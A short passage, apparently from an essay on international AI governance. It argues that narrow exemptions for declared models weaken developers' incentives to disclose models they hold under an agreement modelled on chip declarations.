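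The objection about disclosure is harder to answer. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how most existing chips would come under an international agreement through declarations by their owners. Governments would depend on similar declarations for models, which are much easier to hide. A developer can't openly sell a secret model, so a generous exemption gives it a strong reason to declare what it has. It would have little reason to hide a model worth $36 billion in lawful sales. If restrictions cut those sales to $3 billion, it would lose far less by hiding the model, and a ban on research use would give it a reason to do so, since it could use a hidden model for research in private. Refusing an exemption to undeclared models would otherwise be a strong deterrent, but it deters less when the exemption is worth less.
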